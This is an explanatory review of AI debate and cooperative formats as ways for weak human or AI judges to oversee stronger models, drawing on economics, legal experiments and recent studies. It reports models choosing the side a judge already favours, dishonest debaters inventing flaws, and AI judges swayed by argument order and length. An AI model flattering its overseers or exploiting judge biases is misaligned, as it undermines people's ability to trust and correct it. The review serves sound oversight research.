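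The best rule treats equally strong evidence unequally. Reports about Monday and Wednesday don't defeat each other, so whichever comes first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people may have a similar intuition about what counts as a good reply. When they asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday would be a better answer to Tuesday, 69% chose Wednesday. This preference may look like a fallacy, since each report covers a single day. The result shows that people don't just count arguments, but it doesn't show that they follow anything like the best rule.

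Debate's advantage over a single speaker is small here, at one case in 32, and depends on the debaters taking turns. If they speak simultaneously, even the best rule produces five mistakes on average, which is worse than hearing from Alice alone under the stricter rule. Most of the improvement comes from how the judge interprets the arguments. A weak judge might interpret them well by following a rule someone else designed, but only if every argument is on a list known in advance.

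These models make very different assumptions:

| Model | Effort | What the speakers know and can do | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel and Crawford | None | One speaker knows the facts and can say anything | Know the speaker's bias and allow for it |
| Milgrom and Roberts | None | The parties have evidence, which they can hide but not forge | Understand the evidence; may be naive if interests are opposed enough |
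| Dewatripont and Tirole | Costly and unobserved | Nobody has evidence until they search | Decide correctly on the evidence found |
| Shin | None | Either party may lack proof | Know who is more likely to have proof |
| Glazer and Rubinstein | None | Both debaters know everything and can't lie | Commit to a rule before the debate |

### Experiments with legal procedures

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared the two legal procedures in laboratory experiments in the 1970s. In a 1972 experiment with Allan Lind, they led some participants to expect that a defendant would be guilty. Participants then heard the facts of the case from either one neutral presenter or two opposing ones. The expectation of guilt influenced the verdict less when the presenters were opposed.

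In a second experiment, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*) had participants act as lawyers searching for evidence in a case, and varied how many of the facts favoured each side. Lawyers who represented one party searched harder than neutral ones when the first facts they found were bad for their client. Dewatripont and Tirole later predicted this extra effort, but it can also mislead a judge. Suppose 30 of 40 facts favour the plaintiff. The defence finds all ten of its facts, while the plaintiff's lawyer stops after finding 15. The judge hears 15 facts against ten and may think the case is fairly close, although the full set of facts favours the plaintiff three to one.

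Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures revealed facts that one party was hiding. The adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue about the hidden fact, and the inquisitorial procedure did better when the other party had none. A party without a clue doesn't know what to ask about, much like a debater who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

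People also tend to trust adversarial procedures, whether or not they are more accurate. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, 111 male students faced an accusation they knew to be false, and they considered the adversarial procedure fairer and its verdicts more accurate. People may feel better treated when they have had an advocate, but that isn't evidence that the judge found the truth.

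Taking a side can also change what people believe. *The Adversarial Bias (2025)* argues that playing an adversarial role distorts lawyers' interpretations, beliefs and judgements about the evidence in a case. Spamann (2024) finds that law students who have to argue one side make biased predictions about the case even after a short time. Spamann also cites a study of a student court competition in which the bias remained after most participants had prepared for more than 30 hours.

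Paid experts can also be biased toward the side they work for. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes an experiment in which researchers trained 118 experts and later asked them all to assess sexual offenders from the same four files. Half thought they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on two scales that courts widely use. Such an expert isn't lying, so a judge who looks for signs of dishonesty won't find any. A judge who hears from only one side's expert has no way to notice the bias, but one who hears from both can at least see that they disagree.

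### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a view because someone asked them to. The name comes from a Catholic official whose job was to argue against making a candidate a saint. Many organisations use the same idea to stop groups from agreeing too quickly.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who seemed to disagree sincerely. Small groups discussed a personal-injury case, with one member taking a minority position. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more original ideas and consider more sides of the question. A devil's advocate making the same argument was less effective, and in some conditions the others mainly thought of more support for their existing views. One likely reason is that nobody can change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so the others have less reason to take that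 person seriously.

Nemeth and colleagues measured what people thought about, not whether they reached the right answer. Their results are a reason to be cautious about assigning sides in AI debate, especially if the judge is also supposed to learn from the discussion. But a judge who knows the sides were assigned can ignore how convinced each debater seems and concentrate on the evidence. Sincerity matters less in a debate about checkable facts, because a signed delivery note is equally good evidence whichever side produces it.

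### Is reasoning made for arguing?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) offer a broader reason to expect argument to help. In their theory, human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. People trying to convince others benefit from looking for points on their own side, which would explain my-side bias, while listeners benefit from being harder to fool. The theory therefore predicts that people will reason poorly when working on their own to justify their views, and much better when arguing with someone who disagrees.

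Their best-known evidence is a puzzle with four cards, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. About one person in ten solves a puzzle like this alone, but most groups solved it in experiments.

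Groups do well on this puzzle partly because the right answer is easy to recognise once explained. A member who asks "what if there's an A behind the 7?" needs no authority to persuade the others, because they can see the point immediately. On questions whose answers can't be demonstrated this way, groups often follow the majority, and groups whose members already agree can become more extreme. Mercier and Sperber accept this, because their theory predicts good results only when people disagree and care about the answer.

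The members of these groups had no assigned sides, earned nothing by defeating each other, and could change their minds as soon as they heard a better argument. The experiments therefore support exchanging arguments but provide little evidence about the effect of opposed rewards. They support cooperative formats at least as much as adversarial ones.

Critics accept much of the evidence but question the explanation that reasoning evolved for arguing. The psychologist Jonathan Evans replied that reasoning is also for thinking, since it lets people imagine possibilities and plan for situations they have never met. For example, a hunter might use it to work out how to cross a flooded river, with nobody there to convince. People may also have become good at arguing because they could already reason. For AI debate, how reasoning evolved matters less than whether judges are better at evaluating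 arguments than at producing them. Evidence about people can't settle that for a language model, because it did not evolve by arguing with others.

### When winning goes with being right

A simple calculation shows how much has to go well before a zero-sum reward favours the truth. Suppose one debater defends the right answer and the other the wrong one. The honest debater finds a real flaw in the opponent's case with probability *f*, and the judge recognises it as a flaw with probability *r*. The dishonest debater can always invent a flaw, and the judge believes in it with probability *m*. The judge's reactions to the two are independent. If exactly one debater convinces the judge, that debater wins, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. The honest debater's chance of winning is then

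½ + (*fr* − *m*)/2.

The honest debater has the advantage only if *fr* is greater than *m*, meaning that they find a real flaw and get the judge to recognise it more often than the judge falls for an invented one. If *f* and *r* are both 90% and *m* is 20%, the honest debater wins about 80% of the time.

Checkable evidence separates *r* from *m*. The ferry captain could check nothing, so a true warning about the sandbank and a false one were equally convincing. When *r* equals *m*, even an honest debater who always finds the flaw wins only half the time. One who sometimes misses it wins less often, because a dishonest opponent can always invent one.

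The debaters also need comparable skill. If the honest debater finds the flaw only 30% of the time, and *r* and *m* stay at 90% and 20%, its chance of winning falls from about 80% to 53.5%. A more persuasive liar can reduce this chance just as much by raising *m*.

Finally, the judge must be able to recognise a decisive point when someone makes it. If a judge recognises a real flaw half the time and believes an invented one half the time, the honest debater wins only 47.5% of debates, even when *f* is 90%. The judge needs to see why the flaw matters but, as the card puzzle shows, doesn't need to be able to find it.

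The zero-sum reward gives both debaters an equally strong reason to improve, the honest one by searching harder to raise *f* and the dishonest one by inventing more convincing flaws to raise *m*. How often the honest debater wins therefore depends on which of them improves faster.

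## Does adversarial debate help weak judges in experiments?

When one debater defends the right answer and the other the wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. An experiment with assigned sides therefore measures how well real flaws persuade actual judges compared with invented ones. Accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and means the judges learned nothing from the debate. If judges reach 84% with nothing else to go on, they must be accepting honest objections far more often than dishonest ones.

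Researchers have run experiments on debate with weak judges since 2022, first with people in every role and later with AI models as debaters, judges or both. Debate has usually helped judges who lacked a text that the debaters could quote. When the judge and the debaters see the same material, the results vary a lot between judges.

### Experiments with short stories

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Researchers kept the right answer to each question and one tempting wrong answer.

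In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for each answer and pick out short supporting passages. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. On roughly half the questions, those with the most tempting wrong answers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the passages, which showed them where to look. With the arguments added too, accuracy was 71.7%, so the arguments gave no further benefit. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

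The problem might have been that the writers had not answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a written rebuttal to each argument and allowed 16 carefully selected judges five minutes per judgement. The judges got 74.8% of questions right without arguments and 72.2% after reading the arguments and rebuttals, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

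In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed the design by hiding the story from the judge completely. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges decided when to end the debate, and each extra round slightly lowered their score.

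Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of standard consultancies, which have a single adviser. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time (p = .04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Judges also made different kinds of errors in the two formats. In consultancies, dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the wrong verdicts, the judge never got the key passage out of the adviser. In debates, the opponent could supply that passage. When judges of debates were wrong, the honest debater had often overlooked useful evidence (46% of errors), or the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind (33%).

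When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story and often repeated itself. It was also poor at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Newer models don't seem to have this weakness. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were significantly more persuasive when arguing for something true, but language models were not.

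Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the one that a model rated most persuasive. The story was again hidden from the judge:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

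Selecting for more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but selecting for more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Debate benefited because persuasive models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which is surprising, since they could have asked about whatever they were unsure of.

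The human judges' confidence in these debates was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An overseer could use the confident verdicts and send the other questions to someone with more time.

### Why hiding a text favours debate

Judges who haven't read the story start out close to guessing, so nearly everything the debaters reveal is new to them. The debaters can hide evidence but can't forge it.

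When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, AI judges did worse, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right. The judges did better when debaters could only quote than when they could quote and argue. The debaters' own arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues had found that passages helped their workers but arguments didn't.

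Quotations can't show that something is absent from a text, though. One question in the two-turn study asked what an alien ship mainly wants to do with some travellers it has captured. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says that damaged passengers would displease its masters. The wrong answer fails because the story has no bounty hunters, which neither debater could prove with a quotation. But a judge who can't see the story can still reason that a debater who had a line about bounty hunters would have quoted it.

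In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge isn't missing a text. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four AI models of varying strength as judges. In three sets, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

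When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, three of the four judges did better after a debate than on their own. Without a hidden text, the benefit mostly disappeared. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse after a debate. GPT-3.5 improved slightly (p = .037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. A judge as strong as the debaters also has little to learn from them, so debate may only help when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters.

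Another possible cause, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates, so the comparison may favour direct answering. In the experiments with hidden texts, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the text. If a judge can read the source, showing it to them therefore works better than having two models argue over extracts. Debate is more useful when the source is too long, secret or technical for the judge to read.

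Debate beat standard consultancy on all nine sets, but the open formats, in which the model picks its own side, are a fairer comparison. On the questions without a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer 84% of the time. When it was the judge's only adviser, the judge believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second copy had to argue against it, the judge caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

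In some cases the two effects cancelled out, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Debate could still be the better choice for training, because it would reward fewer wrong answers. Someone who only wants an answer might do as well by trusting the stronger model.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have no prior opinion to defend when a debate is about a made-up story. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. People who oversee AI systems will usually know something about the subject, or think they do, so they may show my-side bias, also called confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also discusses automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and notes that researchers have rarely studied either bias in this setting.

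Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which nearly everyone had views. They divided the judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

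Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges became less accurate after hearing from a single adviser, and they finished 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with the adviser (p < .01). Among sceptics, whose beliefs an overseer might most want to test, debate's advantage over a single adviser was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = .2).

In a study that appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2026, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which they expected people's beliefs to be weak. They wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of those found in living things. Each of the 507 participants saw only one exchange. The debaters and advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

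Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. This let the researchers balance people who started with the right general belief against those who started with the wrong one. Participants then answered a specific question on the same topic, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the second answer. Participants gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read the exchange and answered the specific question again.

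Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correcting for the number of tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, there was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The two groups started ten points apart, which makes their final scores awkward to compare. It is more informative to look at who changed their minds:

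| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

A single adviser moved people toward the right answer about as often as toward the wrong one, as one would expect if they believed whatever the adviser said. A debate was more than three times as likely to change the mind of someone who was wrong as of someone who was right. A single adviser did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 compared with 58 to 68.

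The improvement was real, but the judges were still far from reliable. With two possible answers, 92 coin tosses would score at least as well about one time in eleven. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the wrong general belief, so most of them were still wrong afterwards. Among people who began with the right one, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own, which isn't surprising with fewer than 50 people in each group.

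These judges had no verified quotations, and the rules forbade them to look anything up. They did have some knowledge of their own. Without it, in theory, they should have learned nothing from two opposed speakers whose claims they couldn't check. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that the airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other had to maintain that no such aircraft had ever worked. Anyone who had heard of Concorde could tell which side was making things up. The debates may have helped by reminding judges of things they half knew. If so, they would help less on a subject the judge knows nothing about.

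Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people to read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. They took this as a sign that people applied what they learned from the debate to the second question, but 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

### Juries

A majority vote among several weak judges can be more or less accurate than a single judge, depending on how often each is right. Suppose three judges decide independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A debate therefore has to lead most of the judges to the right answer before voting can help.

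Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate but voted separately. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was statistically significant with both voting methods (p = .028).

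Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method the researchers tried with people, but the weighting itself accounts for little of that accuracy. The number of correct groups rose by 14 under both voting methods, from 31 to 45 with simple majorities and from 33 to 47 with weighted ones. Much of the data also comes from the debate experiment with 92 people, so the jury results partly repeat that experiment's result and don't confirm it independently.

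Another 127 participants read the debate and then discussed it in online chat rooms for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, an improvement that was no longer significant after correction, and was 62.2% after the discussion. The discussion further raised their confidence without making them more accurate, much as a single adviser had. In another version, each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during that discussion, which could also be due to chance.

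### When the judge is an AI model

A company that wants to train a model on millions of verdicts can't ask a person for each one, so most proposals need AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, which differed widely in how they responded:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
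| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate, and only Gemma got significantly worse. Most of the larger models had already learned the answers in training, so debate had little room to raise their scores and could lower them. The three small models at the bottom of the table had more room to improve, but their scores all fell. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), so it wasn't a safe alternative.

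The small models' scores fell partly because of the order in which they read the arguments. The researchers showed them every debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Judges like these mostly favor whichever argument comes first. Averaging the results from both orders prevents either debater from gaining an advantage from its position, but it doesn't help the judge evaluate the arguments.

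To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a general belief that was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. Debate then significantly improved the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%, and of GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%. Other models became more extreme. GPT-5.2 used the debate to support whichever belief it was assigned, so its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when that belief was right but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was wrong.

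The models had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if they met strong reasons to do so. A model that stuck to its view may just have given more weight to the first instruction. These results are therefore weaker evidence about mistaken beliefs than the human results are.

### When correct minorities give way

Some of these AI judges also sat on panels of three or seven models, which read a debate and then discussed it before giving a final verdict. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the members mostly moved towards the majority, whether it was right or wrong.

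Members who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up 29.3% of the time, while those alone in holding a wrong answer switched to the right one 21.1% of the time. This pattern is worrying because debate depends on lies being harder to defend than truths, and the correct minorities had started out more confident. But the difference isn't significant after correction (p = .22) and might not be real. The members were also copies of one model with beliefs the researchers had given them, not human jurors.

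There is better evidence that forcing a panel to agree lowers its accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = .022). Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three members started with the right belief.

Mixed panels did better. When seven judges came from several models and had different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), and judges in the minority were more likely to change their view if it was wrong than if it was right. Because both models and personas varied, the experiment can't show which made the difference. Larger panels were no more accurate than small ones, which makes sense if copies of one model make the same mistakes.

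### Debaters who argue against what they believe

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told one debater to defend an answer it probably knew was wrong, and honesty training may make this harder for a model. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so they adjusted the prompts and the choice of wrong answers to prevent it.

Experiments will overstate how well debate works if models are bad at lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an earlier study from Carro's group, supports this concern because it found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they agreed with. When sides are assigned, this gives the honest debater an advantage even if the truth is no easier to defend. The advantage would disappear if the opposing model was willing to deceive or sincerely believed the wrong answer.

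In the same study, however, judges who compared pairs of arguments directly rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as higher in quality. This may be because a model has to work harder to defend a view it doesn't hold. If the higher-quality argument can be the less persuasive one, a judge who scores debates on quality could reach a different verdict from one who decides which side to believe.

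Letting debaters choose their sides would avoid forcing anyone to lie, but in a real system both debaters might then argue for a judge's mistaken view. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own and then asked the model to choose a side. Models tended to pick the side the judge already favoured.

Speaking order mattered here too. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, whereas Llama and Gemma had favoured the argument they read first. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously. Because a fixed order may not be fair for every judge, researchers need to test for order effects with each new one.

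### Which weaknesses debate helped with

Debate helps most clearly when the judge lacks information that the debaters can quote from a source they can't falsify. Human and AI judges both benefited in this situation, with human debaters and with good AI ones. GPT-4's failure as a debater in 2023 shows that debaters must be competent enough to find the right passage. The 2022 results also fit this pattern, because those judges could search the story themselves.

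The evidence is much weaker for judges who lack ability. In Kenton and colleagues' tests without a hidden text, only one of four judges improved, and only slightly. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the small AI models used as judges tended to get worse. The human judges improved, but they mainly lacked knowledge, and the questions required facts rather than difficult reasoning. None of these experiments shows that debate lets a person judge an argument whose steps they couldn't follow.

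Whether debate corrects a judge's systematic errors depends on the error. Debate corrected some people's mistaken beliefs, though most of those who started with one were still wrong at the end. It did not correct AI judges' preference for whichever argument came first. Khan and colleagues' AI judges preferred longer arguments, even weaker ones, until the researchers imposed a word limit. In both of these cases, people identified the bias and then changed the rules to fix it. The debaters had not yet trained against these judges, so they had no practice in exploiting biases that nobody had noticed.

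Most of these experiments compare debate with a single adviser, so they can't separate the benefit of rebuttal from the benefit of hearing two sides. Arnesen and colleagues could separate them because they also tested double consultancy, in which the judge hears both sides from two advisers who don't rebut each other. On easier questions, their judge was right 73.5% of the time with one adviser, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%.

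Hearing a second side therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's nine-point lead on the easier questions and more than half of its lead on the harder ones. Rebuttal helped only on the harder questions, and only slightly. Debaters working together to find the answer could also present the best case for each possibility, but none of these experiments compared them with adversarial debaters.

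## Do cooperative formats work better when the judge is weak?

Researchers have tested several formats in which AI models help each other find the answer instead of trying to win, but cooperation means something different in each. In Jiang and colleagues' Disagreement Resolution, two advisers can change their minds until they agree. Chen and colleagues keep the debaters on opposite sides but ask them to help the judge. Elasky and colleagues let a critic endorse another model's answer if it finds nothing wrong.

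All three formats include instructions to cooperate but no reward for doing so. The judges are also AI models. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not weaker AI models, so a format that helps a small model by sparing it a confusing debate may help a person less.

### Double crux

Disagreement Resolution adapts double crux, a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) for two people who disagree and want to find out who is right. Suppose one person thinks schools should require uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. They look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that would settle the first question for both of them. In CFAR's example, the claim is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. If that turned out to be false, the supporter would give up on uniforms, and if it turned out to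 be true, the opponent would accept them. They could then investigate whether the claim is true.

To find such a claim, each person first lists, alone, what would change their mind, and then they compare lists. If the shared claim is still too vague, they look for a crux of that claim. The idea is that people know best what their own beliefs depend on. In an ordinary argument, each side guesses what supports the other's view and hides what supports its own.

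A judge could benefit too, because the claim about clothes is easier to check than the whole question of uniforms. The halving procedure for counting primes also ends in one small claim, but the opponent looks for the weak point, whereas in double crux each person volunteers their own. CFAR lists good faith and a willingness to be wrong as requirements for double crux. It compares its account of the technique to a folk recipe, and Duncan Sabien calls it preliminary in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook.

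### How Disagreement Resolution works

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a procedure for two AI advisers and a judge:

1. Each adviser answers a multiple-choice question alone and gives four or five steps of reasoning.
2. If the answers differ, each adviser reads the other's reasoning and lists every conflict it can find, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument.
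3. Each adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads both final answers with their reasoning and decides. It can overrule the advisers even if they agree.

The advisers move at the same time, so they can persuade each other and swap answers. Each adviser has to list conflicts but, unlike in double crux, doesn't have to say which of them, if resolved, would change its mind.

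One test question was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 found (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o answered 3 + 3 × 7, which leaves out a 7. In an ordinary debate, Claude pointed out the missing number, but GPT-4o had to keep defending its answer and ended by claiming that it had used all four numbers, which did not persuade the judge. Under Disagreement Resolution, GPT-4o could have conceded as soon as it recognized the mistake, and the judge would have had no dispute to settle.

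### Better than debate, but not than the better adviser

Jiang and colleagues tested the format on 620 expert-level questions from three sets: GPQA, which covers the sciences, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest. They kept only questions on which the two advisers disagreed and one of them was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker. The table averages the results over every combination of advisers, judge and question set:

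| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations, and in eight of them the lead was too large to put down to chance. On average, judges in debate did no better than if they had tossed a coin between the two advisers' answers, which would score about 50%. In one combination on Humanity's Last Exam, the judge scored only 32.6% with debate.

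Debate also did worse than double consultancy, which presents both sides without rebuttals. Hearing two sides helped these judges, but rebuttals made them less accurate. Rebuttals had never reduced the accuracy of Arnesen and colleagues' judge.

An overseer who knew which adviser was better could have scored slightly higher by ignoring the discussion and always trusting that adviser. But overseers usually don't know this in advance, and the better adviser may differ between subjects. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a smaller sample in which each adviser was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in eleven of the twelve combinations, with an average accuracy of about 59% compared with 42%. Always trusting the same adviser would have scored about 50%, so Disagreement Resolution did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

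The judge contributed little to this result. The advisers reached agreement on about 98% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A program that copied the consensus would have scored about the same, although Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as checking it. The 62.1% therefore measures how often two strong models are right after they have talked.

### When agreeing beats arguing

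A short calculation shows when an overseer should let advisers settle a dispute between themselves. Let *T* be the share of cases in which they agree on the right answer and *W* the share in which they agree on the wrong one. The remaining cases, 1 − *T* − *W*, stay in dispute. Let *q* be the judge's chance of picking the right side of a live dispute. If the judge always accepts an agreement, the accuracy of the cooperative format is

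*T* + *q*(1 − *T* − *W*).

In a debate with fixed sides, every case is a live dispute, so the accuracy is *q*. Cooperation does better if *T* + *q*(1 − *T* − *W*) is greater than *q*, which simplifies to

*T*/(*T* + *W*) > *q*.

In words, the advisers' agreements must be right more often than the judge would be after hearing them argue.

Suppose *T* is 0.62 and *W* is 0.36, which is close to the overall result for Disagreement Resolution, and the judge picks the right side 55% of the time. When the advisers agree, they are right in 0.62/0.98, or 63%, of cases. The cooperative format is therefore more accurate, at 63.1% compared with 55%. The disputes that survive the discussion may be harder than average, but they make up only 2% of cases, so even a judge who guessed on all of them would lower the format's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

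Now suppose the advisers share a blind spot, perhaps from learning the same mistake in the same textbooks. They still agree 98% of the time, but the chance that both are right (*T*) falls to 0.45 and the chance that both are wrong (*W*) rises to 0.53. Only 46% of their agreements are right, and the cooperative format's accuracy drops to 46.1%, nine points below debate's. The judge can't tell this situation from the previous one, because the advisers agree just as often in both.

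Something similar happened when GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude started with the right answer on 63.6% of them, but after the discussion the judges were right on only about 38%. Since the judges almost always accepted the answer the advisers agreed on, Claude must have given up a right answer on about a quarter of the questions. Debate did only slightly better, at 39.5% on average, but double consultancy, in which the advisers don't interact, scored 57–58%.

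The condition also explains why a stronger judge gains less from a cooperative format. The advisers determine *T* and *W* before the judge is involved, while *q* rises with the judge's ability. With *T* at 0.62 and *W* at 0.36, debate becomes the better format once *q* passes 63%. Jiang and colleagues found such a reversal when they added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. These differences are small and come from one pair of advisers, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

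In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people judging debates about stories they couldn't read were right 88% of the time. Cooperating advisers would do better only if more than 88% of the answers they agreed on were right. A judge who can rely on genuine quotations therefore has much less reason to let the advisers settle the answer in private.

All these figures exclude questions that both advisers get wrong. If the advisers start with two different wrong answers, each can only keep its own or adopt the other's, so Disagreement Resolution can't reach the right answer, and neither can a debate between the same two answers.

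### Advisers who are confident when wrong

Jiang and colleagues prove that Disagreement Resolution beats debate when the judge is sufficiently weak and the advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

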